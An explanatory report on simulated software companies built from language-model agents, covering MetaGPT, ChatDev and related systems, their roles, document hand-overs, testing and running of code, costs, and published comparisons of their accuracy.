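# Simulated software companies built from language models: roles, tools and the risks of letting the tester run code

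## What a simulated software company is

A simulated software company is a computer program that assigns the jobs in a software firm to several copies of a language model, which work in sequence to turn a request into a finished program. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and continues it. The user types a one-sentence request. One copy, the product manager, writes down what the software must do. Another, the architect, plans its parts, an engineer writes the code, and a tester checks it. The two best-known systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev, both date from 2023.

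MetaGPT's package page uses 2048, a sliding-number puzzle, as an example. The user types a single command with the words "Create a 2048 game", and the system fills a folder with code, user stories (short accounts of what a player wants to do), an analysis of competing products, a list of requirements and a description of how the parts of the program exchange data. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of the system on seven tasks drawn from a set that includes mini-games and data visualisation. An average run took about nine minutes and produced a small program of about 250 lines in five files.

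### Agents, roles and the right to run code

In this field, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop. A surrounding program sends the model a text, called the prompt, acts on the model's reply where it can, adds the outcome to the prompt and sends it all back for another round. The instructions that state the agent's job stay the same from round to round. The rest of the prompt grows as the program adds messages from other agents, earlier attempts and error reports, and it serves as the agent's memory.

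A role is the job described in those instructions. In MetaGPT, Hong and colleagues give each role a name, a profile, a goal and a set of constraints. They define five roles: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and QA engineer (the tester). All five may use the same model, although MetaGPT has let users assign a different one to each role since version 0.7.0, released in February 2024. Unlike employees of a real firm, who differ in training and experience, two agents may differ only in their instructions, what they have read so far and the tools they can use.

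A tool is a function that the surrounding program carries out at the agent's request. The model only produces text. When it writes a request for a web search, the program runs the search and adds the results to the next prompt. The people who build the system therefore decide what each agent can do beyond writing text. Hong and colleagues let the product manager search the web and the engineer run code.

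Running code works like any other tool, but its effects are much broader. Execution rights allow an agent to start real processes on a machine. An agent that lacks them can still read a program and predict that a certain loop will never end. If it has them, it can run the program and get back the right output, an error message with a line number, or nothing because the loop never ends. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the engineering terms static testing for reading the code and dynamic testing for running it, and its system does both in turn.

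Letting the tester run code can catch errors that a review misses. A reviewer that only reads code is itself a language model, and it can miss an error for the same reasons that led another copy to make it. Hong and colleagues found that agents in early versions of MetaGPT overlooked certain errors during review, so they added a step that runs the code. Running code is riskier than reviewing it, however, because a program can do anything that the user's account permits, including deleting files and opening network connections. Unless something prevents it, the program can also read the access key for the user's model provider, which MetaGPT's setup instructions place in a file in the home directory.

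### The waterfall model

Most simulated companies order their work by the waterfall model, which divides a software project into phases and finishes each one before the next begins. The requirements phase settles what the software must do, and the design phase settles which parts it will have and how they connect. Coding then produces the parts, and testing checks the result. Each phase ends with something written that the next phase can start from.

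Qian and colleagues explicitly adopt the waterfall model in ChatDev. The user's request replaces the requirements phase, and the system then goes through design, coding and testing. Coding is divided into writing the program and completing its unfinished parts, and testing into code review and a trial run. MetaGPT's agents also work in sequence, but the sequence is longer because a product manager first turns the request into a full requirements document.

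Dividing software development into phases suits language models. Qian and colleagues argue that a model still struggles to turn a written request into working software in a single step, and phases divide the job into manageable pieces. Each phase also takes in text and produces text, as a language model does. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so it helps that each phase needs the result of the previous one but not the discussion that led to it. Earlier research had applied deep learning to single phases, with separate data, training and model designs for each, and Qian and colleagues object that the resulting methods were never integrated. A general language model removes that obstacle because it can write both a requirement in English and a function in Python.

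The one-way flow can carry an early mistake through to the finished program. If the product manager misreads the request, the architect designs for the misreading and the engineer implements that design. The tester may then pass the program because it matches the documents. A real firm's client would probably complain along the way, but the user of a simulated firm may see nothing until the end. Since September 2023, however, ChatDev has offered a mode in which a person plays the reviewer and makes suggestions to the programmer.

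### Where the idea came from

People wanted to automate programming long before language models existed. Hong and colleagues trace this goal to PROW, a system Waldinger and Lee introduced in 1969. It turned specifications in formal logic into Lisp programs, so its users had to know formal logic. Requesting a program in ordinary English became practical only with large language models, and at first a person still had to steer the model at every step.

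In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) tried to remove the person who steers the model, because steering takes knowledge that users often lack. Someone who knows nothing about trading, for example, will not write good prompts for a trading program. The researchers instead had two agents talk to each other. In their example, a human proposes a trading bot for the stock market and names two roles, a stock trader and a Python programmer. A separate agent first makes the idea specific by saying that the bot should watch social media for comments on a stock and trade on their mood. The trader then gives instructions, and the programmer answers each with a solution, until the trader declares the task done.

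The procedure can be written as two formulas, where *M*ₜ is the conversation up to time *t*, *U* is the instructing agent and *A* is the assisting agent. The instructing agent writes the next instruction, *I*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ), and the assisting agent replies with a solution, *S*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*M*ₜ, *I*ₜ₊₁). Both are added to the conversation, and the cycle repeats. Apart from the opening prompts, each agent works only from what the two have already written. The formulas include no compiler, test or human, though Li and colleagues describe an optional critic, human or machine, that can choose between proposals.

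Without firm instructions, the assistant in a pair began to give orders, repeated its instructions back or sent empty replies, and some conversations went in circles endlessly. Li and colleagues countered this with firm wording in the opening prompts, including the command "Never flip roles!" They called the technique inception prompting because humans write only the opening prompts, and the agents then prompt each other. In their evaluations, both human judges and GPT-4 preferred the pairs' solutions to those from a single call to gpt-3.5-turbo. This was encouraging for cooperation between agents, though a judge's preference is weaker evidence than a program that runs.

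*CAMEL* appeared in March 2023. The teams behind two simulated companies, ChatDev and MetaGPT, both published code on 30 June 2023, and their papers followed in July and August respectively. For ChatDev, Qian and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, adopted *CAMEL*'s inception prompting and assigned pairs of agents to the phases of the waterfall model. Hong and colleagues, led from the Chinese company DeepWisdom, developed MetaGPT. They name *CAMEL* as the research closest to theirs, discuss ChatDev alongside it and criticise both for letting agents communicate in free conversation.

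Both teams were working on the same problem. A language model sometimes states a falsehood confidently, which researchers call a hallucination, and in a chain of model calls the next call treats it as true. Hong and colleagues write of "cascading hallucinations" in naively chained models and compare the effect to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along. Suppose that five agents work in a row, that each passes on a sound result 90% of the time, that mistakes are independent and that nobody checks the work. The chain then succeeds 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59%. The numbers are invented, and real mistakes are not independent, but the example shows why a longer line of specialists can do worse than one generalist unless something catches errors on the way.

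The coding errors that Qian and colleagues list are programs with missing pieces, programs that will not run and programs that do something other than what the user asked for. They blame much of this on vague instructions, so they have the assisting agent ask for details, such as the exact name of a missing software library, before it answers. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, regard idle talk between agents as a source of error, such as a product manager and an architect asking each other about lunch, and replace most of it with documents in fixed formats. Both teams agree that someone eventually has to run the program.

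### What became of MetaGPT and ChatDev

Neither project is still mainly a simulated software company. DeepWisdom turned MetaGPT into a commercial product, MGX (MetaGPT X), and launched it on 19 February 2025. Users describe a website, app or game in ordinary language, and a team of agents builds it. DeepWisdom renamed the product Atoms on 13 January 2026, according to KrASIA's *From MetaGPT to Atoms, DeepWisdom leads China's push into vibe coding*.

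The agents' roles have changed along with the product's name. The Star's *Ant-backed Chinese AI agent developer DeepWisdom aims to help solo entrepreneurs* (2026), a South China Morning Post report, lists a team leader, an engineer, a product manager, a data analyst, an architect, a researcher and a specialist in search-engine optimisation. The list has no tester, although Atoms (2026), announcing $31 million in new funding, still includes testing among its agents' stages of work. DeepWisdom has also widened the product's aim, and now offers it to people who want to start a business alone. Atoms can also create advertising campaigns, according to Compare the Cloud's *DeepWisdom's Atoms AI adds Google Ads automation*.

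MGX gained 500,000 registered users in its first month, according to the company. The Star reported that it was producing more than 10,000 applications a day in September 2025, but that figure does not show how many of them worked or were used. Atoms says on its history page that the product is built on MetaGPT but does not say how much code the two still share, so findings about the open-source system may not all apply to the commercial one.

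The open-source MetaGPT remains available, but it changes slowly. As of 1 October 2026, the newest version on its package page was 0.8.2. The last release in the page's news list is 0.8.0, from March 2024, and the last news item is the launch of MGX. RepoPilot's *FoundationAgents/MetaGPT* (2026), an automated summary of the repository from 20 June, dated the last change to the code to about four months earlier. The sample configuration still names GPT-4 Turbo, a model several generations old. Foundation Agents, a research organisation that DeepWisdom's founder also leads, now hosts the code. The MIT licence allows anyone to keep using and altering the system, whatever DeepWisdom does with it.

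ChatDev has been more actively developed and has moved further from its origins. OpenBMB, the open-source group behind the project, announced a new version called DevAll on 7 January 2026 (*ChatDev 2.0*, 2026). It is a general platform on which users assemble their own teams of agents without writing code, for tasks such as making charts, 3D models or research reports. OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0 Release* describes the change as a move away from the "virtual software company". The original company, with its chief executive, technology officer and programmer, is still available as version 1.0 on a separate branch of the code, which the developers label "Legacy", and as one of many ready-made workflows in the new platform.

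The latest ChatDev release found for this report is 2.2.0, which was out by late March 2026. Its release notes list a Python kit for starting workflows from other programs and a connection to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can now use existing ChatDev teams or have new ones created. A directory entry by Enterprise DNA records a later update to the code on 29 June 2026.

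## How MetaGPT divides the work and hands it over

MetaGPT's five agents follow a standard operating procedure (SOP), which sets the order of the steps and the format of what each step must produce. Companies write SOPs so that an employee can take over a job without a long talk with the colleague who had it before. Hong and colleagues wrote MetaGPT's SOP into the agents' prompts. The work passes from the product manager to the architect, the project manager, the engineer and then the tester.

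Suppose a user types "Write a command-line expense tracker". In a command-line program, the user types a line such as "add 4.20 coffee" and gets a line of text back. The request leaves nearly everything open, including what to record about each expense, where to keep the records and which totals to show. This example is fictional, but its documents follow the formats that Hong and colleagues print for their own run, in which a user asked for a drawing program.

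### The role profile

MetaGPT's source code sets out the engineer's role profile, with its name, goal and constraints, in *engineer.py* (alexanderwu, 2023), a file published under the user name of Chenglin Wu, DeepWisdom's chief executive. The engineer is named Alex, and its goal is to "write elegant, readable, extensible, efficient code". Its constraints are to write modular, maintainable code that follows a style guide such as Google's, and to use the same language as the user's request. The product manager is named Alice, the architect Bob, the project manager Eve and the tester Edward.

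A profile like this describes how the model should behave, but the instructions for what to write come mostly from the agent's actions. Each action is a single job with its own instructions, such as WriteCode for the engineer or WriteTasks for the project manager. Hong and colleagues also prescribe a format for each role's output. The headings Alice has to fill in probably affect the result much more than the name does.

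### From the request to the tests

The product manager starts from the user's sentence, can add results from a web search, and writes a product requirements document (PRD) describing what the software has to do. In the printed run, the PRD restates the request, then gives product goals, user stories, an analysis of competing products, a requirement analysis and a requirement pool, which lists the functions to build. Each part has a fixed heading, and under most headings the model writes a list in Python notation, so a program can extract single items without interpreting the text.

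For the expense tracker, the goals might be quick entry, clear monthly totals and records that are still there after the program closes. Each user story has the form "As a user, I want X, so that Y". One could be "As a user, I want to record an expense in one line, so that I can do it at the till", and another could be "As a user, I want to see what I spent this month, so that I notice when it is too much". The requirement pool puts adding, storing and totalling expenses first, deleting an entry second, and export to a spreadsheet last.

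The product manager decides what the program is for, including details the user didn't explicitly request, and has more to decide when the request is short. Hong and colleagues tried both short and detailed requests on five tasks. Requests of about 13 words on average led to programs of 178 lines, while requests of about 42 words for the same tasks led to 257 lines. A user who cares about particular functions is therefore better off naming them in the request than relying on the PRD to include them.

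The architect reads the PRD and decides how to build the program. Its design document begins with the general approach, such as which software libraries to use, and gives the project a name. A file list follows. The data structures define what the program stores about each thing it handles, and the interface definitions state what each function is called, what it takes in and what it returns. A sequence diagram shows which part calls which, and in what order. The last heading is for anything unclear. For the expense tracker, a shortened design could look like this:

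```
Approach:    Python only; keep the records in a text file
Files:       expense.py, storage.py, report.py, main.py
Data:        Expense = amount_in_cents (whole number),
                       category (text), month (text)
Interfaces:  load() -> list of expenses
             save(list of expenses)
             monthly_total(list of expenses, month) -> whole number
Sequence:    main calls load, adds the new expense,
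             calls save and prints a confirmation
Unclear:     nothing
```

The design turns the PRD's requirement for a monthly total into a named function with two inputs and one output. The engineer will write *report.py* and *main.py* in separate steps, so the names must match. If one file defines *monthly_total* and the other calls *total_for_month*, the program fails. The design also specifies details that a user is unlikely to mention, such as storing amounts in whole cents to avoid the small rounding errors that computers make with decimal fractions.

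The project manager reads the design and produces the task list, with one task per code file. In the released code, this list is in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and the engineer's part of the program creates a separate writing job for each file name. For the expense tracker, the list would be, in order, *expense.py*, *storage.py*, *report.py* and *main.py*, with *main.py* last because it uses the other three. The document adds little beyond the order of work, which is a modest gain for four files and a single engineer but would matter more in a project with many interdependent files.

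The engineer writes the files one at a time. Hong and colleagues describe an engineer that works from the product requirements and the design, but in alexanderwu's code the instructions for a new program draw on the design and the task list and leave out the PRD. A comment in the code explains that this keeps the prompt short. The engineer still looks at the other code files, though the comment sets the aim of doing without them too: with a clear enough division of tasks, the model should be able to write any file from the design alone. In *report.py*, the central function might come out as follows:

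```
def monthly_total(expenses, month):
    return sum(e.amount_in_cents for e in expenses
               if e.month == month)
```

The program saves each finished file with a record of the design and task documents behind it. A second model call can review every file, but this option is off by default. When all the files exist, the engineer summarises the code, and another model call judges whether anything remains to be done. If the reply contains the word "YES", meaning that nothing remains, the program alerts the tester, Edward. A setting can also send the code on regardless of the reply. The message to Edward is empty because the code is already in the project folder.

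The tester reads the code and writes unit tests, which are short programs that call one function with known inputs and compare its answer with the correct one. For *monthly_total*, a test might create March expenses of 4.20 and 10.00 and an April expense of 3.00, then check that the total for March is 1,420 cents. If a test fails, repair begins. The tests give the first concrete examples of correct answers, since the earlier documents only describe functions.

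In the run that Hong and colleagues print, this last hand-over is less smooth than planned. The architect planned a file named *color_picker.py*, and the engineer wrote it. The tester's file uses the class (a bundle of data and functions) in *color_picker.py*, but the line that would load the class is only a comment. Beside it, the tester suggests moving the class to a file named *color_picker.py*, where it already is. As printed, the test would stop with an error before checking anything. The tester apparently did not have, or did not use, the layout that the architect had set three steps earlier.

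### The message pool and the activation rule

The agents publish most of these documents in the message pool, a shared store that all of them can read, instead of sending them directly to one another. Hong and colleagues point out that several roles need the same document; the architect and the engineer, for example, may both have to look something up in the PRD. If agents exchanged everything one to one, the number of possible connections would grow quickly, from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20. With a pool, an agent publishes a document once, and any agent that needs it can fetch it without asking and waiting for a reply.

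An agent that read everything in the shared message pool would fill its prompt with text irrelevant to its job, so MetaGPT uses subscriptions. DeepWisdom's *Agent Communication*, a page of MetaGPT's official documentation, describes how they work. Each message contains its text, the sender, the addressees (everyone by default), a label that identifies the action behind it and, optionally, a version of the content that programs can process. Agents subscribe to labels, and the program that surrounds them, called the environment, delivers each message to the agents subscribed to its label.

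The engineer, for example, subscribes to WriteTasks, the label on the project manager's task list. Because it subscribes to the action rather than to Eve, the project manager, a developer could replace Eve with another agent that performs the same action without changing the engineer. The final hand-over is an exception. The engineer addresses its message to the tester by name, "Edward", so anyone who renames the tester also has to change the engineer's code.

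MetaGPT's developers later separated the messages from the documents. According to the change notes in alexanderwu's file, messages have carried a file's name instead of its contents since November 2023. The documents are kept in the project folder, and agents use the message pool to find out where they are. In Hong and colleagues' design, each agent also has its own memory in addition to the shared one.

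Subscriptions determine what an agent sees, and a further rule determines when it acts. In the words of Hong and colleagues, an agent starts "only after receiving all its prerequisite dependencies", meaning every document that its job requires. As pseudocode, an outline of a program in plain words, the rule is:

```
repeat until no agent has anything left to do:
    for each agent:
        collect new messages with labels it subscribes to
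        if all the documents its job requires have arrived:
            do the job, using those documents
            publish the result in the message pool
        otherwise:
            wait
```

When the user asks for the expense tracker, only the product manager has what it needs, so the other four agents wait. The architect starts when the PRD is ready, the project manager starts when the design is ready, and the remaining agents follow in the same way. The order of work follows from what each role is waiting for, without a supervisor agent that calls on the others.

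Under the paper's rule, an agent waits for all its prerequisites, but in the released code one suitable message is enough for it to start. The engineer agent in alexanderwu's code subscribes to six labels, takes the first new message and starts work if that message is of a suitable kind. An example in DeepWisdom's documentation likewise has an agent that acts on either a new subtask or feedback on earlier work.

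The difference hardly matters in the standard company. The task list requires a design and the design requires a PRD, so when the last document arrives, the earlier ones already exist. The difference would matter if two agents worked in parallel and a third needed both results. For example, if a security specialist reviewed the expense tracker's design while the project manager drew up the tasks, an engineer following the looser rule could start coding before the review arrived. Whoever built such a team would have to add a check for both documents.

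### Why documents and not conversation

Hong and colleagues chose documents mainly to avoid the distortion and small talk they expected from free conversation. A fixed format also requires a decision under each heading, which makes omissions easier to notice. Two agents could discuss the expense tracker at length without deciding where to store the records, but a person or a simple program can see when a design document lacks a file list. The documents also remain in the project folder, so a user can open them later and find where the program went wrong.

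MetaGPT's agents read and write a lot of text to hand work over. Hong and colleagues report averages over 70 tasks for a version that did not run its code. A typical project had about 240 lines of documents in three files, more than the 192 lines of code those documents were meant to prepare. The models read about 26,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) per project, including instructions and documents that other agents had already written, and wrote about 6,200. At 2023 model prices, this cost about $1.12 per project.

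A more serious objection is that the reader of a document cannot ask its writer questions. ChatDev's assisting agent asks for missing details before it answers. MetaGPT's architect can write its doubts under the heading for unclear points, but the procedure has no step for the product manager to respond. Hong and colleagues maintain that the documents "contain all necessary information". That is true only if the writer anticipated what the reader would need, which human writers of specifications often fail to do.

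Hong and colleagues' experiments do not show whether agents work better by filling in forms or by talking freely. MetaGPT beat ChatDev in their tests, but the two systems also differ in their roles, prompts and repair steps. A fairer test would keep MetaGPT's five roles and repair steps but let the agents talk freely instead of filling in forms. They removed roles and the running of code in separate tests, but they did not try this variation.

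### Inherited mistakes and misplaced files

The design for the expense tracker mistakenly stores the month of each expense as text, such as "March", without the year. The engineer follows the design, and *monthly_total* adds up every expense marked "March", as specified. The tester reads the code and writes a test with March and April expenses, which passes. The program works until the following March, when the total for the month also includes the previous March's expenses.

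Every agent after the architect did its job properly. Catching the mistake would have required comparing the data structure with the user story, which asked for spending "this month". Neither the project manager nor the engineer is asked to do this, and in the released code the engineer's instructions do not include the PRD. The tester checks whether the function does what the code suggests it should do.

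The run printed by Hong and colleagues may contain a mistake made at an earlier stage. The user asked for a program "such that you can draw an image with it", but the PRD describes a colour meter, which shows the numerical colour values of whatever is under the mouse pointer. So the architect named the project *color_meter*, planned to read colours off the screen, and wrote under the last heading, "The requirement is clear to me." The requirement was clear from the PRD alone, but nothing in the architect's document suggests that the architect compared the PRD with the original request.

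However, this is weak evidence that the product manager misread the user, because the printed texts may come from more than one run. The engineer's code opens a window for choosing a colour, which suits a drawing program better than a colour meter, and the finished program in the last picture is a drawing program. Hong and colleagues do not comment on the mismatch. The example still shows that an architect can faithfully follow a PRD for the wrong product.

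*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares the original 2023 release of MetaGPT with four other ways of organising five agents, using the much newer models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. MetaGPT had the lowest overall accuracy of the five methods. Before its engineer begins, MetaGPT fixes a plan of which files to write, what each contains and the order to write them in, and the agents cannot revise it afterwards. In the paper's own method, LATTE, the agents keep a shared plan of subtasks and can add to it or reassign work as they learn more.

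Mieczkowski and colleagues attribute this partly to MetaGPT planning before it knows enough about the task. One task was to repair a signal-processing library in which they had planted eight bugs, one per function. A programmer would run the tests first and use the errors to decide what to do. MetaGPT's architect and project manager had to plan the repair before any agent had run anything. Another task was to find patterns in 400 employee records whose column names revealed nothing about their contents. It became clear which columns mattered only during the analysis, after the plan was complete.

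The other problem they describe is that MetaGPT put files where its architect had planned them instead of where the task required them. In their third task, the agents had to extend two existing classes in a text-processing library and fill in six files that already had names, such as *sentiment.py* and *pipeline.py*. A hidden set of tests then checked the library, so even correct code would be useless if it were in a new folder chosen by the architect. Each MetaGPT agent works on the previous agent's output, so the engineer may never compare the planned location with the actual project folder.

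Another team's results help to separate the two explanations, rigid planning and misplaced files. Like MetaGPT, this team drew up a full plan at the start and could not change it, but its agents worked directly in the project's files. It did far worse than the LATTE team on the debugging task, as one would expect if rigid planning was the problem. On the library task it did as well as LATTE, while MetaGPT did far worse than both, so a fixed plan alone cannot explain MetaGPT's result there. Misplaced files are a plausible cause, but the teams also differed in their prompts and tools, and Mieczkowski and colleagues do not count how often MetaGPT misplaced a file.

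Hong and colleagues built MetaGPT to create a new program from a short request, which leaves the architect free to choose where files go. All three tasks of Mieczkowski and colleagues began with existing material and required results in particular places, which also put MetaGPT at a disadvantage. Their findings therefore apply more to using MetaGPT on an existing project than to asking it for a new expense tracker.

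Later releases reduce some of these problems. alexanderwu's file includes a mode for extending an existing project, which the developers added in November 2023, after the release that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested. In this mode the engineer first writes a plan of changes, based on the existing files and the new requirement. If the task documents change, the engineer rewrites the files that depend on them, so corrections to those documents can reach the code. Someone still has to find the mistake first. The engineer sends messages only to itself and to Edward, so it does not ask the architect to reconsider the design.

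A user could do so by reading the design before the engineer starts. In the expense tracker, adding a year to one line of the design would have been enough. However, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that users of their 2023 system found it difficult to interrupt an agent or to restart the procedure from a chosen point. They also experimented with a way for the team to learn from experience. Before each new project, every agent reviews feedback from earlier projects and rewrites the constraints in its own profile. An architect could learn to store full dates next time. The mechanism changes only these constraints, not the document formats or the routes between agents.

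## Other ways of dividing the work

MetaGPT's agents pass documents down a fixed line of five roles. Other systems change how agents hand over work, who is on the team, how many agents there are and when the plan is made. Each change targets a particular kind of failure and also affects the number of model calls. More calls usually make a run slower and more expensive.

### ChatDev's chat chain

ChatDev's agents settle each step by talking in pairs. Its design, coding and testing phases contain five subtasks, and in each one an instructor says what to do next and an assistant proposes a solution. A chief executive and a chief technology officer handle the design. In code review, a reviewer tells a programmer what to change, and in the trial run a tester and the programmer work through the errors. Qian and colleagues call this sequence of dialogues the chat chain. They chose pairs because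 two agents reach agreement more easily than a larger group.

In every dialogue, the program first gives both agents instructions that state the subtask, their roles, the tools they can use and the conditions for stopping. The agents then take turns, and each sees what both have said so far in that phase. When they agree, the assistant begins its reply with a fixed marker to signal to the program that a solution follows. A dialogue also ends after 10 rounds, or earlier if two revisions leave the code unchanged.

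Qian and colleagues write a subtask as *T* = τ(*C*(*I*, *A*)), where *C* is the conversation between the instructor *I* and the assistant *A*, and τ extracts the solution from it. Only the solution moves on to the next phase. For the expense tracker, the design pair might consider storing amounts as decimal numbers, identify the rounding errors and settle on whole cents. The programmer's prompt would then specify whole cents without giving the reason. Leaving out the discussion keeps the prompts short, but a reviewer whose prompt lacks the reason could later suggest decimals again.

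With the chat chain, the model does not have to write a whole program in one step. The chain is also meant to keep earlier discussions from distracting agents from their own task.

If every round consists of one instruction and one reply, the dialogues for five subtasks of 10 rounds use at most 100 model calls, before any extra questions. Typical runs must use far fewer, because ChatDev's average program took only about 22,900 tokens and many of the calls have to include the code so far. The single-agent system GPT-Engineer used about 7,200 tokens and 16 seconds per program, while ChatDev took 148 seconds. The dialogues also often led ChatDev's agents to add features the user had not requested, such as a graphical interface or harder levels in a game. Qian and colleagues regard these as potential improvements, though a user who wanted a simple program may disagree.

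### Asking before answering

ChatDev's assistant can ask for details before it answers, instead of guessing what a vague instruction means. Qian and colleagues call this communicative dehallucination and use it in code completion, code review and the trial run.

Suppose the expense tracker stops with an error during the trial run, and the tester tells the programmer that a module (a file of ready-made code that a program must load by name) is missing. The programmer asks which module is missing and which file needs it. The tester answers that *report.py* uses Python's *datetime* module without loading it, and the programmer adds the missing line. The example is invented but typical, since missing modules accounted for about 46% of the errors in ChatDev's trial runs.

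In symbols, with → for a request and ⇝ for an answer, the two patterns are:

```
Ordinary dialogue:     ⟨ I → A,  A ⇝ I ⟩
With questions first:  ⟨ I → A,  ⟨ A → I,  I ⇝ A ⟩,  A ⇝ I ⟩
```

The inner brackets contain the assistant's question and the instructor's answer. This exchange can repeat before the assistant gives its solution.

Each exchange deals with one concrete problem, so a program with several problems needs several, and every question adds two calls. When Qian and colleagues switched the mechanism off, the share of programs without unfinished placeholders fell from 56% to 47%, and the share that ran fell from 88% to 84%. The second difference is small, perhaps because the trial run already catches many of the same errors. Asking probably helps most when the instructor has information that the assistant lacks, such as the text of an error message. Without such information, the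 instructor may invent the answer, since it is another copy of the same model.

### Recruiting roles for the task

MetaGPT and ChatDev use the same roles for every request, but a team writing a physics simulation might benefit more from a physicist than from a chief executive. *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the usual practice of writing role descriptions by hand, which requires people to understand the task beforehand. Its system starts with a recruiter agent, which reads the request and writes descriptions of suitable experts. For the expense tracker, these might be a Python developer, a bookkeeper, an interface designer and a tester.

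One of the experts, the solver, then proposes a program, and the others review it. The solver revises its proposal until the reviewers agree or the rounds run out. In the coding experiments with GPT-4, an additional agent then wrote tests, and the system ran the program against them. An evaluator compares the outcome with the original request. If it finds the result inadequate, it sends its criticism to the recruiter, which can change the team of experts before the next attempt.

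Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a calculator that GPT-4 built twice, once as a recruited group of agents and once as a single expert. Both versions worked, but the group's also had distinct colours, accepted keyboard input and handled errors better, after suggestions from an interface designer, a tester and the evaluator. This single example does not show how often a group would do better.

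The recruiter decides which experts to create but not how many. Chen and colleagues used four for coding and two for mathematics, where they had found that adding reviewers made wrong criticism more likely. With GPT-3.5, roughly 10% of the errors on a set of maths problems arose when an agent abandoned a correct answer after another agent wrongly criticised it. They did not see this with GPT-4.

If the four coding experts are one solver and three reviewers, a problem solved on the first attempt takes seven calls: one for the recruiter, four for the experts, one for the test writer and one for the evaluator. Each revision runs the solver and the reviewers again, which adds four calls. If the evaluator rejects the result, the whole procedure starts again.

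### Two agents and a script

A smaller team can avoid much of this overhead. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *AgentCoder* that the larger teams use too many tokens on coordination and that their tests are too often wrong. Their system has a programmer, a test designer and a test executor. The executor is an ordinary Python script that runs the program against the tests, so only the programmer and the test designer use a language model.

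The test designer reads the same task description as the programmer but does not see the code. It writes tests for normal inputs, unusual ones such as an empty list, and very large ones. If a test fails, the script sends the error message to the programmer, which revises the program up to five times.

This arrangement is supposed to keep tests from repeating mistakes in the code. MetaGPT's tester, which reads the code first, did not detect the missing year in the expense tracker. A test designer given only the request for monthly totals might have included expenses from two years. It would still have had to come up with that case, but the faulty code could not have influenced it.

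Huang and colleagues compared their design, which has a separate test designer, with a single agent that wrote the code and then the tests in the same conversation. They checked the tests against the reference solutions of two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. With GPT-3.5, 61% of the single agent's tests were correct on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, compared with 88% and 90% of the test designer's.

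Two agents can still misread a task in the same way. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a function has to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold. If the closest two are exactly 1.0 apart and the threshold is 1.0, the answer should be no. The test designer wrote a test that expects yes, and the programmer made the same mistake without seeing the test, so the faulty program passes. If only the test is wrong, the script sends a correct program back to the programmer for repair, because the design has no way to send a test back to the test designer.

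The test designer also has to know which functions to test. Each HumanEval problem gives the name and inputs of a single function. A whole program has many functions, and someone would have to define them, as MetaGPT's architect does, before the programmer and the test designer could work separately.

AgentCoder needs two model calls if the first program passes its tests, and one more for each repair, so it should never need more than seven. Running the tests requires no model calls.

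### Making the plan at run time

The developers of all these systems set the order of the steps. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argued in *Think-on-Process* that different projects need different processes, and had a model choose the steps for each request. Their team, which included Chen Qian, the first author of the ChatDev paper, used ChatDev's roles to carry out the work.

The model receives the request, explanations of the available phases and some examples, and then writes a sequence such as "design, coding, testing". After the agents follow the sequence, the system records whether the finished software compiles, meaning that the computer can process the code. Some sequences made no sense, such as those that placed testing before coding or included an invented phase named "UsernameSet".

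Lin and colleagues kept the sequences that had succeeded in at least about 30% of their runs. Since a good sequence can fail by bad luck, the system first reruns some of them, choosing those with the highest score on this formula:

1 − *Q*/*n* + √(ln *N* / *n*)

*Q* is the number of successful runs of a sequence, *n* is its total number of runs, and *N* is the total number of runs across all sequences. The score is higher for sequences that often failed and for those with few runs. With 1,000 runs in total, a sequence that succeeded in 2 of 4 runs scores 1.81, while one that succeeded in 20 of 40 scores 0.92. The system would therefore retry the first, because there is less evidence about it.

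The system then combines the successful sequences into a written description and adds it to the model's prompt. With GPT-3.5, the success rate for games rose from 30% to 67%, although software that passes a compiler check may still do the wrong thing. Each run took about eight minutes and required one call for the sequence in addition to ChatDev's dialogues. To collect the experience, Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences, which would take over 130 hours if run one after another.

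Think-on-Process can choose a different sequence for each request, but its agents cannot change it once they have started. LATTE, the system that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested against MetaGPT, lets its agents change the sequence while they work. One agent, the lead, reads the request and divides it into subtasks, about four on average. It records them in a task graph, a diagram whose arrows show which subtasks must wait for others. Four other agents, the workers, carry out the subtasks. Each worker sees only its own subtask and those directly before it in the graph, while the lead sees the whole graph.

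A subtask can start when all the subtasks it depends on are complete. Mieczkowski and colleagues call the set of subtasks that are ready to start the frontier. In the expense tracker, *storage.py* and *report.py* both depend on *expense.py*. Once a worker finishes *expense.py*, both files enter the frontier and two workers can write them at the same time. The remaining workers stay idle and make no model calls. *main.py* has to wait until both files exist.

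Workers can claim subtasks from the frontier, mark their own as complete and add new ones. For example, a worker that noticed the missing year in the expense tracker could add a subtask to correct it. Only the lead can assign a subtask to a particular worker, take it away, close it or order a check of finished work. Mieczkowski and colleagues write that the lead accepts or rejects the workers' proposals, but their published algorithm has no separate approval step.

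Besides rigid plans, the graph addresses two problems that arise when agents work at the same time. Agents overwrite each other's work, and one stuck agent can delay the rest. LATTE's agents overwrote earlier work about 4 times per run, compared with 23 times in a team with a lead but no graph and 35 in a team without a lead. In 36% of runs, LATTE's lead took a subtask away from a worker that was making too little progress.

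An average LATTE run lasted 9.8 rounds, and agents were each active in about half of them on average. For five agents, this suggests roughly 24 calls, plus up to five for the initial plan. A version with a fixed plan needed less supervision by the lead but took 15.9 rounds and used 297,000 tokens instead of 148,000. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that the overhead of planning may outweigh its benefits on short or simple tasks.

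### The designs compared

| System | Who sees the user's request | Who can send work back | Are roles fixed? | Is writing tests separate from running them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | The product manager; later roles work mainly from documents | The tester, after a failed test, but not as far back as the design | Yes, five | No, the tester does both |
| ChatDev | At least the design pair; later pairs build on agreed solutions | The reviewer and the tester, to the programmer | Yes | It runs the program itself instead of separate tests |
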